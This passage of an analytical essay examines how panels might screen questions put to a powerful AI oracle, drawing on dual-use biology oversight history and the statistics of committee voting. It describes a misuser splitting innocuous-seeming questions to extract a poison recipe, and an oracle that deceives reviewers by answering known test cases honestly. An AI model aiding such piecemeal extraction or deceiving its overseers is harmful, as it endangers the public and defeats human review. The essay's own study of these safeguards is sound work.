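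Experts were often right as well. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, a page of posts from the same autumn, Aaronson (2026) describes how a startup used a Claude model to prove a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009. The proof ruled out a kind of quantum speed-up that most specialists already thought impossible. Harvey's remark also implies that most of OpenAI's answers agreed with prevailing opinion. A panel that always trusted the consensus would therefore have usually been right, but it could not have known in advance which consensus would prove wrong.

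### Answers that add up

A reviewer who correctly guesses every answer can still miss a danger that builds up over many answers. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities.

A poisoner with a list of 1,048,576 recipes, only one of which works, would need about 2,870 years to try them all at one a day. If he instead asked the oracle questions that each cut the list in half, he would have 128 recipes left after 13 answers, about four months' work, and the right one after 20. The questions wouldn't need to mention poison, because he could ask which solvent suits a certain compound, or whether a reaction needs heat.

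No single answer looks important. The first leaves the asker with more than 1,400 years of tests, and the last saves him at most one test. A reviewer who estimated either answer's harm by itself would correctly put it close to zero. The harm of an answer depends on which answers the asker already has, so reviewers can't find the harm of the whole set by adding up separate estimates.

One remedy is for the panel to keep a record of past answers and judge each new question against it. Governments do something similar when they classify by compilation, which lets them treat a collection of harmless facts as secret. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly. A thousand answers make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Software could search them, but only for combinations that somebody had already recognised as dangerous. The poisoner could also split his questions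 among several friends, or fill the gaps from textbooks and other AI systems, which the panel's record wouldn't cover.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it safe to use several low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from short lists of replies, only if people can check and score each answer before asking for the next. Checking stops the oracles from jointly passing a harmful message. It wouldn't stop the poisoner, who wants true answers, because true answers would pass the check.

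A panel could instead limit how much any one person may learn. The limit would have to be very tight, since 13 yes-or-no answers were enough to bring the recipe within reach. It would also restrict a chemist looking for a medicine just as much.

### Judging the worst possible answer

Reviewers may not need to predict the answer at all. They could look at every reply the oracle is able to give and approve the question if they would accept the worst of them. This is the strongest argument for question review. In symbols, it replaces the average harm with

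max H(a), for a in L,

where L is the list of permitted replies. Reviewers who follow this rule don't need to know how likely each reply is. They need a short list, which Yampolskiy's fixed options provide, and some way of finding out if the reply is wrong, which is a reason to prefer questions with checkable answers.

The rule works well for a question like which of eight existing drugs to test first, because pharmacologists can look up all eight and the oracle can't name a ninth. It also works when the answer is a surprise, as it was for mathematicians in October. Reviewers who were sure the answer to the multiplication question was "no" would still have had to consider what would happen if it was "yes".

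It helps much less with the 1,000 enzymes. If the oracle can design anything, the worst possible answer to every question is a dangerous enzyme, so the panel has to refuse every question and lose 995 useful answers. The laboratories could instead submit ten designs of their own with each question and have the oracle choose the best. But the panel would then have to examine 10,000 designs, and the oracle could no longer invent a new enzyme, which was the reason for asking it.

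Even when a question has only two possible replies, reviewers have to understand what each would mean to the person who receives it. They would see the danger of a "yes" if someone asked whether a certain mutation lets a virus spread through the air. They might miss it if the question was whether one protein binds to another, even though a virologist could draw the same conclusion from the reply. Reviewers also have to consider replies together, because twenty that are acceptable individually can still identify a dangerous recipe. A panel that always assumed the worst possible combination of replies would soon have to refuse almost everything.

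Some answers are hard to check even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss asking an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If people fund only its choice, they have nothing to compare the result with. They could also fund a project picked at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. One comparison costs twice as much and proves little, since the random project may be unlucky. A long series would show whether the advice was any good. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions with self-fulfilling answers, such as which stock will rise most, but reviewers can often spot those from the wording alone.

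Checking protects people from false answers, but many of the most harmful answers would be true. Aaronson expects some algorithms found by AI to break cryptographic systems now in use. Such an algorithm would be among the easiest answers to check, because anyone could try it on an encrypted message, but that would also make it more useful to a thief.

### Reading the answer before releasing it

If reviewers need the answer to judge a question, they could let the oracle produce it and then decide whether to release it. Biologists could then test the 1,000 enzymes on human cells in a secure laboratory and discard the five dangerous ones, which reviewers could not identify from the original questions, however carefully they read them.

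Answer review works only if the reviewers understand what they are reading. Harvey is one of the few people who know all the details of the 2021 multiplication algorithm, on which OpenAI's algorithm builds directly. After two weeks of hard work, he understood only a small fraction of the main paper and relied on the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it. The model seemed to take in the whole paper within a few minutes.

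Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. She found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without an AI's help. About a month after its release, having studied it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave a three-hour public lecture on how it works, though the lecture did not reach one of the main parts of the analysis. Specialists can come to understand an AI's answer, but it may take them weeks, and they may have to trust another AI to help them. Mathematicians have software that can confirm a proof is correct, but no comparable program can confirm that an enzyme is harmless or that a terrorist would have no use for an idea.

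Anyone who reads a dangerous answer could leak it. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 1% chance of leaking an answer, the chance that at least one leaks it is nearly 10%. Adding reviewers may improve the panel's judgement, but it makes leaks more likely.

Using both kinds of review would therefore make sense. A panel could refuse a question when the worst plausible answer is something even its members should not learn, such as how to make a pandemic virus. It could let the oracle answer most other questions but withhold the answers until someone has tested them. The 1,000 enzymes belong in the second group, provided the laboratory testing them is secure.

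### Asking another AI, or the oracle itself

Before the oracle answers, the panel could ask a weaker AI to predict what it will say. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, some meant to improve a program's score and others to worsen it. They then ran the changes and compared the results with five models' predictions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would go up or down, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. The weakest, Kimi K3, was right about the direction 69% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 13% of the variation.

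All five models underestimated the largest changes. When a change had twice the typical effect, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 times the typical effect on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5 times. This is partly reasonable, since a forecaster with incomplete information should stay closer to the average than the results do. But even reasonable forecasts will then tend to understate extreme outcomes, which reviewers most need to know about. Simulated people can have a similar weakness. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments responded in the same direction as real ones, and that such simulations can be informative even when they misjudge the size of an effect.

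A weaker model predicts the oracle's answer most reliably when the panel has the least need for a prediction. If the weaker model can design a dangerous enzyme, anyone with access to it can get the design, so refusing to ask the oracle protects few people. If it can't, its harmless guess is little evidence of what a better designer would produce.

The model's uncertainty may be more useful than its guess. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. A panel could therefore approve questions with predictable answers without sending them to the full committee, and give those with wide ranges a closer look or an answer review.

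Such a panel should consider high estimates of harm as well as average ones. In Vivalt's data, picking the top tenth of effects by their high estimates instead of their average estimates changed between 21% and 40% of the selections. A panel that ranked questions by average harm could likewise miss many questions with a small chance of a very harmful answer. Vivalt also found that the models tended to do better when a study had a longer description. This suggests panels should ask for a full account of the planned work, though a dishonest asker can also write a long one.

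The oracle would be much better able than a weaker model to judge whether its own answer was dangerous. In the designs by Bengio and his colleagues, the system makes this judgement automatically. A panel could do something similar by asking the oracle, before each answer, whether releasing that answer would cause serious harm. The oracle would reply "yes" or "no", and nobody would need to read the answer.

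Reviewers could ask the oracle whether answering a question would be dangerous, but relying on its reply assumes that it is honest and can foresee what people will do with its answers. They could test it on questions whose answers they already know are dangerous, though a deceptive oracle could tell the truth about those and lie about the others. Reviewers would be safer if they let a "yes" block a question but never treated a "no" as a reason to approve one. A dishonest oracle could then cause false refusals, but it couldn't make them approve a question they would otherwise have rejected.

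The warnings would be an information hazard. An honest oracle asked about the 1,000 enzymes would identify the five dangerous ones, and anyone who saw the list would know which five to pursue by other means. The panel could keep the list secret and give every refused asker the same reply, but the five laboratories would still know that the panel had refused their questions. Refusing some harmless questions at random would help hide the five dangerous ones, but some useful questions would then go unanswered.

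### What computability theory rules out

Some writers have argued that reliably judging an answer before it exists is impossible in principle. Alfonseca and co-authors, in a 2016 paper that Armstrong and O'Rourke cite, based their argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker could tell whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

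The argument applies to a procedure that must give the right verdict on every possible program. A panel doesn't have to meet that standard, because it can refuse whenever it is unsure. At worst, a question it can't judge leads to a false refusal. The panel can also restrict what it considers. For example, if a program must stop within a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation and see what it does. If an oracle can only choose among eight drugs, the panel has eight cases to review.

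The theorem is more relevant to answer review when the answer is a piece of software. Reviewers have no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, so they would have reason to demand code in a restricted form, with a proof that it behaves as intended. The theorem is hardly relevant to the enzymes, because a reviewer who could solve Turing's problem would still have to find out what each enzyme does to human tissue.

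## Dual-use research oversight: judging experiments before their results

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also help someone cause serious harm. In biology, committees, funders and journals have tried to identify it for more than twenty years, sometimes before an experiment begins and sometimes only when the paper is ready to print. Reviewing an experiment before it begins closely resembles question review, because reviewers read a plan and have to guess what the experiment will find and what harm the result might do.

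### The mousepox experiment

Australian researchers wanted to control mouse plagues with an altered mousepox virus that would make the animals infertile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the biosafety committee at CSIRO, the national science agency, reviewed the possible risks to people and the environment before the work began, and a government committee on genetic manipulation gave final approval. The researchers had pointed out that the altered virus might suppress the animals' immune systems and kill them, but they considered this unlikely because the mice were genetically resistant.

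The modified mousepox virus killed many of the mice, including vaccinated ones and ones from resistant strains, and the team published the result in 2001. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains why this alarmed people outside mouse research. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and altering smallpox in a similar way might produce a virus that escaped the vaccine.

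The possibility of a lethal virus had therefore come up in advance and been judged improbable. The reviewers were probably right about the risks they had to consider, since a mouse disease in a laboratory posed little direct threat to people. The threat came from what a reader of the paper might do with a different virus, and a committee that reviews accidents has no particular reason to think about readers. An oracle's panel could overlook the same kind of risk if it asked only whether acting on an answer would be safe.

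Better-informed reviewers might have made more use of the warning. Other scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports the original team's argument that earlier work by others already pointed towards ways of making viruses deadlier. But it is much easier to see which earlier papers mattered once the result is known.

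People also disagreed about whether the paper did harm. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another group might otherwise make a dangerous virus by accident. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough, which encouraged work on smallpox drugs. Others thought it should have stayed secret.

A 2003 report from the US National Academies was meant to give reviewers the question that the Australian committees had lacked. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resist drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, hide it from tests, or turn it into a weapon. The report recommended that existing biosafety and recombinant DNA committees review such experiments for security risks before the work began.

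### Two papers on bird flu

The best-known dispute over such experiments began in 2011, after the experiments were finished. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. The US government had funded both projects.

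Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel with members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and national security.

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. The journals could announce the findings but should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Board members thought the benefits, such as knowing which mutations to watch for in wild birds, did not justify the risk to security. They wanted people with a legitimate need for the details to get them privately.

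In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers.

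The board met again on 29 and 30 March and explained its decisions in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that nobody could quickly misuse the revised papers. As they read the data, neither team's mutations appeared to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New field evidence had persuaded them that knowing the mutations might help officials watch for a pandemic. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less.

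The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his virus did spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted that the mutations would be much use for surveillance, because viruses in the wild might evolve differently.

These people did not have to forecast the result, because they had the finished papers. They could also question the authors and had heard a classified briefing, yet they split two to one over what one of the experiments had produced. Reviewers who had seen only the research proposals probably would not have agreed more.

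The board also had fewer options in March than in December. Officials had in effect ruled out publishing a shortened version, so members had to vote for everything or nothing, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The reason, according to board member Ken Berns in *One Study, Two Paths*, was that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Some of the 12 may therefore have voted for full publication while still preferring the solution they chose in December.

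Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained about the process in a letter that leaked in April. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his charges. CIDRAP, the research centre he directs, published the article through its news service. He wrote that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had designed the agenda to produce the outcome that occurred, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them, and that nobody who tracked bird flu in the field had spoken about whether the data would help. He thought the security briefing was nearly useless because it left out the risk that careless researchers would copy the experiments.

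CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes how Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected its charges. She said that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that an official from the WHO and another from the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She answered the charge about conflicts of interest by saying that the board itself consisted of impartial experts. This doesn't really answer his objection, because even impartial members have to rely on specialists for facts they can't check.

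*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. By then, after months of answer review, the board had in effect recommended question review by advising the government to identify such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript was ready to print.

### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The government had issued a new policy on the day the board met in March 2012, and it added rules for universities and other institutions in 2014. Under both, a project needed review only if it used one of a small number of listed agents and toxins and was also one of the seven listed kinds of experiment. Institutions had to set up panels of at least five people to judge the projects that met both conditions.

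A separate framework followed in 2017 for research expected to create or use enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A group in the federal health department reviewed such projects before the government funded them, but only if the funding agency referred them. By 2021, only three projects had reached the group. Perhaps very few scientists proposed such work, or perhaps the agencies read the definition narrowly.

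In May 2024, the government merged the two systems and lengthened the list of agents, effective 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the new policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the order paused federal funding for "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them, until officials wrote stricter rules. They had 120 days to do so. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

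The replacement took 441 days. Agencies meanwhile suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all the earlier policies. It drops the list of agents and covers work with any biological agent. Research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, most of them similar to the experiments of concern, and can also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information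 hazard, which the Australian committees had not been asked to consider. Federal agencies may not fund such research.

Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still receive money, but it has to pass several people first:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could qualify and confirms the decision in writing.
2. A panel of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps to write an assessment of the risks and benefits, and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes.
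3. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and looks for risky projects that scientists have failed to declare.
4. A single national board reviews the declared projects, if possible within 90 days, and advises the agency.

The board may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared no risk. This could let it estimate how many of the statements are wrong, a figure that review systems usually lack. If the board audited a quarter of the statements and found five that were wrong, it could estimate that there were about 20 in all. An oracle's panel could make the same kind of estimate by sending a random sample of cleared questions to a second group of reviewers.

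Scientists have to keep reassessing their work after it is approved. If it seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. They can lose their funding just for failing to recognise an unexpected danger.

As of early December 2026, only some of the system's deadlines have passed. The national board was due to be set up by 18 October, and guidance to institutions was due by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review procedures exist.

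ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes the policy as a single, clear standard in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports an objection from the American Society for Microbiology that the broad categories would hamper work on infectious disease.

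### How seldom reviewers object

Figures collected by Rappert show that formal reviews before 2014 almost never found anything to worry about. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after 2003, three (about one in 5,300) went to extra security review. *Nature*'s publishers received 74,000 biology papers between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 (about one in 2,600) as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down because the science was weak.

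Such low rates could mean that dangerous work is rare or that reviewers miss it. Nobody kept systematic records of what reviewers decided or what happened afterwards, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

Rappert gives several reasons to suspect that reviewers miss risks. Scientists usually do the first check themselves, and surveys suggest that few of them think about misuse. Reviewers tend to take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks, which is hard to find because bioterrorism is rare and would-be attackers hide what they can do. They also judge each paper separately. Since most papers add only a little to earlier ones, few look dangerous on their own, much like the poisoner's twenty questions.

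In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their work because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey suggests that people working on a project sometimes see dangers that never reach a formal review.

### Whether experts agree

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested whether experienced reviewers see the same dangers. The study used four projects from iGEM, an international student competition in which teams engineer living things. Each project had raised some concern, but none involved a listed agent or experiment, so American rules would not have required a review. Eighteen experts and 49 students read four to eight pages about each project they assessed,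 answered questions adapted from a US government guide, and rated the risk from one to five. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of the share of all synthetic biology research that could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

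The experts also disagreed about what to do. Greene and colleagues offered eight possible measures, from extra training to stopping the project, and two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of them. That is only slightly more than chance, since two people who picked measures at random at the experts' average rate, 2.43 of the eight, would agree on about 58%. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to change or stop a project, but mainly because most experts wanted to do neither.

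One project aimed to control cockroaches with a fungus that could evade their immune systems. iGEM's organisers regard it as a near miss and tightened their rules the following year. The experts gave it the lowest average risk rating of the four projects, and none of them wanted to stop it. The organisers may have overreacted, but if they were right, the experts shared a blind spot, and adding more reviewers like them would not have helped.

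Two of the eight experts who assessed another project, on protecting crops, would have stopped it. If a quarter of all qualified reviewers felt the same way, the chance that a panel of five contained none of them would be

(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%.

For a project that one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51%. Two institutions could therefore follow the same rules and hold very different discussions only because of who happened to be on their panels.

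Real panels probably do better than this. Greene and colleagues chose borderline cases, and their experts worked alone and couldn't question the teams. Discussion lets people pool what they know, though it can also strengthen a view they already share. The percentages are also rough, because so few experts judged each project. But committees are most useful for borderline cases, since a harmless project doesn't need five experts to approve it.

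A better form may not help much either. The students rated each project twice, before and after working through the official questions, and their average ratings hardly changed.

### Lists and judgement

The strongest argument for a list is that people can tell in advance what it requires. A scientist in Boston can look up an agent in a minute and get the same answer as one in Seattle, and committees can spend their time on the few projects that qualify. That consistency matters a good deal if reviewers disagree as much as Greene's experts did.

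A list contains only what its writers thought of. Mousepox was not on the American list of agents, so the experiment that started the debate would not have needed a review under the policies of 2012 and 2014. Requiring both a listed agent and a listed experiment reduced false refusals but widened these gaps. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone could clearly separate hazardous biology from the rest, because an attacker could learn how to defeat even an ordinary drug from knowing how it works. A published list also shows a malicious person what to avoid mentioning.

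Reviewers using their judgement can catch a dangerous experiment that isn't on a list, but only if somebody recognises it. Under the 2026 policy, a project has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", while outcomes that are possible but "highly unlikely" don't count. The mousepox team had called a lethal virus unlikely, so a scientist with the same plan today could honestly declare no risk. Dropping the list of agents would have removed one barrier to reviewing the experiment, but this definition might still have excluded it.

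Vague standards can also stop harmless work. A scientist who could lose five years of grants for misinterpreting a phrase in the policy may choose a duller experiment, and no committee will record the abandoned one as a false refusal. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the paper by Lewis and colleagues, expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

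A list is therefore a sensible way to decide what must go to a committee, but anything not on it shouldn't be assumed safe. For the rest, a short questionnaire can prompt people to think about misuse without a full review. *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes a set of yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation and examples from published research. Greene and colleagues suggest turning points on which reviewers regularly agree into fixed rules. For instance, more than 80% of assessments of a project to produce a psychedelic drug recommended better security, so that could become standard for such work. An oracle's panel could build its list in the same way, starting with questions it had already refused.

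### Stopping halfway

A laboratory experiment can take months, and the scientists doing it may notice something odd long before they finish. The 2026 policy relies on this when it requires them to stop and report within 24 hours. Approving an uncertain project is less risky when it can be stopped partway. A panel that approves questions for an oracle would not have this second chance, because the oracle gives its answer all at once, and the first sign of danger may be the finished design for a dangerous enzyme.

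Being able to stop an experiment partway helps less when the danger lies in the information. By the time the Australian mice had died, the researchers already knew the one fact that mattered. Stopping then could have prevented only further experiments and perhaps publication. Halting an experiment after it has revealed an idea hazard like this protects people no better than withholding an oracle's answer after reading it.

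The operators of an oracle could divide a question into parts so that reviewers could stop it partway. A laboratory that wanted an enzyme could first ask which general approach to try, then request an outline, and receive the full design only after reviewers had read both. This would take longer, and it would work only if the reviewers judged the parts together. If a system worked on a task for hours or days, reviewers might also read its intermediate results and stop the work. That would help only if the results were clear enough to understand and honestly reported.

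An oracle's operators should find it easier to withhold an answer than the biosecurity board found it to withhold Fouchier's findings. Fouchier had described them at a conference before the board gave any advice, and his laboratory was in another country. An oracle's operators could hold the only copy of an answer. They would still need a way to give it to people who could use it for protection, and the board's experience suggests setting this up before the first dangerous answer appears.

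Secrecy can also stop people from finding out that an answer is wrong. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. An oracle's panel that kept every alarming answer secret would have the same trouble telling real dangers from mistakes.

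The American rules mostly don't apply to questions put to an AI. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has named as a concern. Apart from that exception, a federally funded scientist needs a review only when a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. This is reasonable as long as making a dangerous agent is much harder than designing one, but it doesn't stop the design from reaching someone whose laboratory takes no federal money. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

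## How votes on a panel turn into error rates

The number of objections a panel needs before it refuses a question can matter as much as how well its members judge. Eight experts judged the crop-protection project for Greene and colleagues, and two of them wanted to stop it. If the eight had formed a committee, those two would have stopped the project under a single-objection rule but not under a majority rule. If reviewers judge independently, the binomial formula gives a panel's error rates from those of its members, just as it gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

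### Seven reviewers

Suppose a panel of n reviewers refuses a question if at least m of them object. If each reviewer independently objects with probability x, the panel refuses the question with probability

R = Σ C(n, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n−j), added up from j = m to j = n.

Here j is the number of reviewers who object, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from a panel of n. For a harmless question, R is the false refusal rate, and for a dangerous one, 1 − R is the false approval rate.

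Suppose seven reviewers each object to a dangerous question with probability 0.8 and to a harmless one with probability 0.1. If one objection is enough to block, a dangerous question gets through only when all seven miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2⁷, or about 0.001%. But a harmless question gets through only when nobody objects by mistake, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the panel refuses about 52% of harmless questions.

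If four reviewers must object to block a question, the panel approves a dangerous question whenever three or fewer object. This happens for about 3.3% of dangerous questions, mostly with exactly three objections (2.9%). The panel refuses 0.27% of harmless questions. By comparison, a single reviewer would approve 20% of dangerous questions and refuse 10% of harmless ones.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula to study how organisations choose projects. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones, and the best number of approvals rises as the proposals get worse. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of people added. In the model, members want the same thing and only vote yes or no, whereas members of a real panel can also discuss their reasons.

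### When most questions are harmless

Suppose the panel receives 100,000 questions and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Under the four-objection rule, it approves about 3 of the 100 dangerous questions and refuses the other 97, along with about 270 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About three quarters of its refusals are therefore mistakes, so someone who looked only at the refusals might think the panel far too cautious, even though it refuses fewer than three harmless questions in 1,000.

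The votes on a question also indicate how likely it is to be dangerous. A reviewer is eight times as likely to object to a dangerous question as to a harmless one (80% versus 10%), and 4.5 times as likely to approve a harmless question as a dangerous one (90% versus 20%). Changing one approval to an objection therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 8 × 4.5, or 36. The chance that a question is dangerous is about 1 in 800 with exactly three objections, about 1 in 23 with four, and 62% with five.

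The best rule depends on b, the value of a harmless answer, and h, the average harm from approving a dangerous question. The panel should refuse questions with four objections if h is more than about 22b, and those with three if h is more than about 800b. Between those values, the four-objection rule is best.

| Objections needed to refuse | False approvals | False refusals | Best when a false approval costs as much as |
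|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 52% | 1.04 million to 37 million harmless answers |
| 2 | 0.04% | 15% | 29,000 to 1.04 million |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 800 to 29,000 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.27% | 22 to 800 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.02% | 0.6 to 22 |

If one false approval does more harm than 37 million harmless answers do good, the panel should refuse even the questions that nobody objects to. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) prove a similar result for any group of independent advisers. The best decision ignores the advisers if one kind of error is bad enough compared with the other, or if one option is likely enough to be right from the start.

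Their theorem also shows how to combine advisers of unequal skill. Each vote should have a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the probability that the adviser is right. Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One adviser of the first kind should therefore outvote seven of the second, whose combined weight is 2.84. To use weights like these, a panel would need each member's record on questions with known outcomes.

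### Nine-tenths approval

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed nine-tenths approval for a public vote, but the same fraction is stricter on a small panel. Nine tenths of seven is 6.3, so on a panel of seven, all the reviewers would have to approve. On any panel with fewer than ten members, a single objection would block the question.

A panel of ten could approve a question despite one objection. With reviewers like those above, it would approve about 0.0004% of dangerous questions and refuse 26% of harmless ones, making fewer errors of both kinds than the panel of seven. Adding a tenth member to a panel of nine would cut false refusals from 61% to 26% because the rule would no longer require unanimity.

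In a public vote, the outcome would depend on exactly how many people objected by mistake. If each voter independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless question, the question would fail about half the time, however many people voted. With millions of voters, it would almost always pass if the chance were 9% and almost always fail if it were 11%.

### Adding more reviewers

The usual argument for a large panel comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for an odd number of people who choose between two options by majority vote. If they vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With the reviewers above, a panel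 of seven deciding by majority misses 3.3% of dangerous questions, and a panel of 21 misses about 0.1%.

A majority vote reduces errors only if each reviewer is right more than half the time. If reviewers each recognised only 40% of dangerous questions, a majority of seven would miss 71% of them, compared with 60% for one reviewer alone. A majority of 101 would miss about 98%. The panel could still be useful if it required fewer objections to refuse a question. If two of the seven were enough, and each reviewer objected to 10% of harmless questions, the panel would miss 16% of dangerous questions and refuse 15% of harmless ones. A larger panel would do better still if it set the required share of objections somewhere between 10% and 40%.

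A split vote is poor evidence that a panel is working badly, because members of an accurate panel will often disagree. The seven original reviewers would unanimously object to only 21% of dangerous questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but about 61% of votes have at least two advisers on each side.

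Independence is a much less realistic assumption. Reviewers who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they read the same application, trained in the same methods or sat through the same bad briefing. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that the votes of many expert panels depend on a shared body of evidence and only indirectly on the truth. If someone applying to use an oracle leaves out the one fact that would alarm a reviewer, adding more reviewers will not help, because they will not know it either.

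A common model of dependence between votes has an outside opinion leader. Each member follows the leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as reliable as the members, the correlation between any two members' votes is π².

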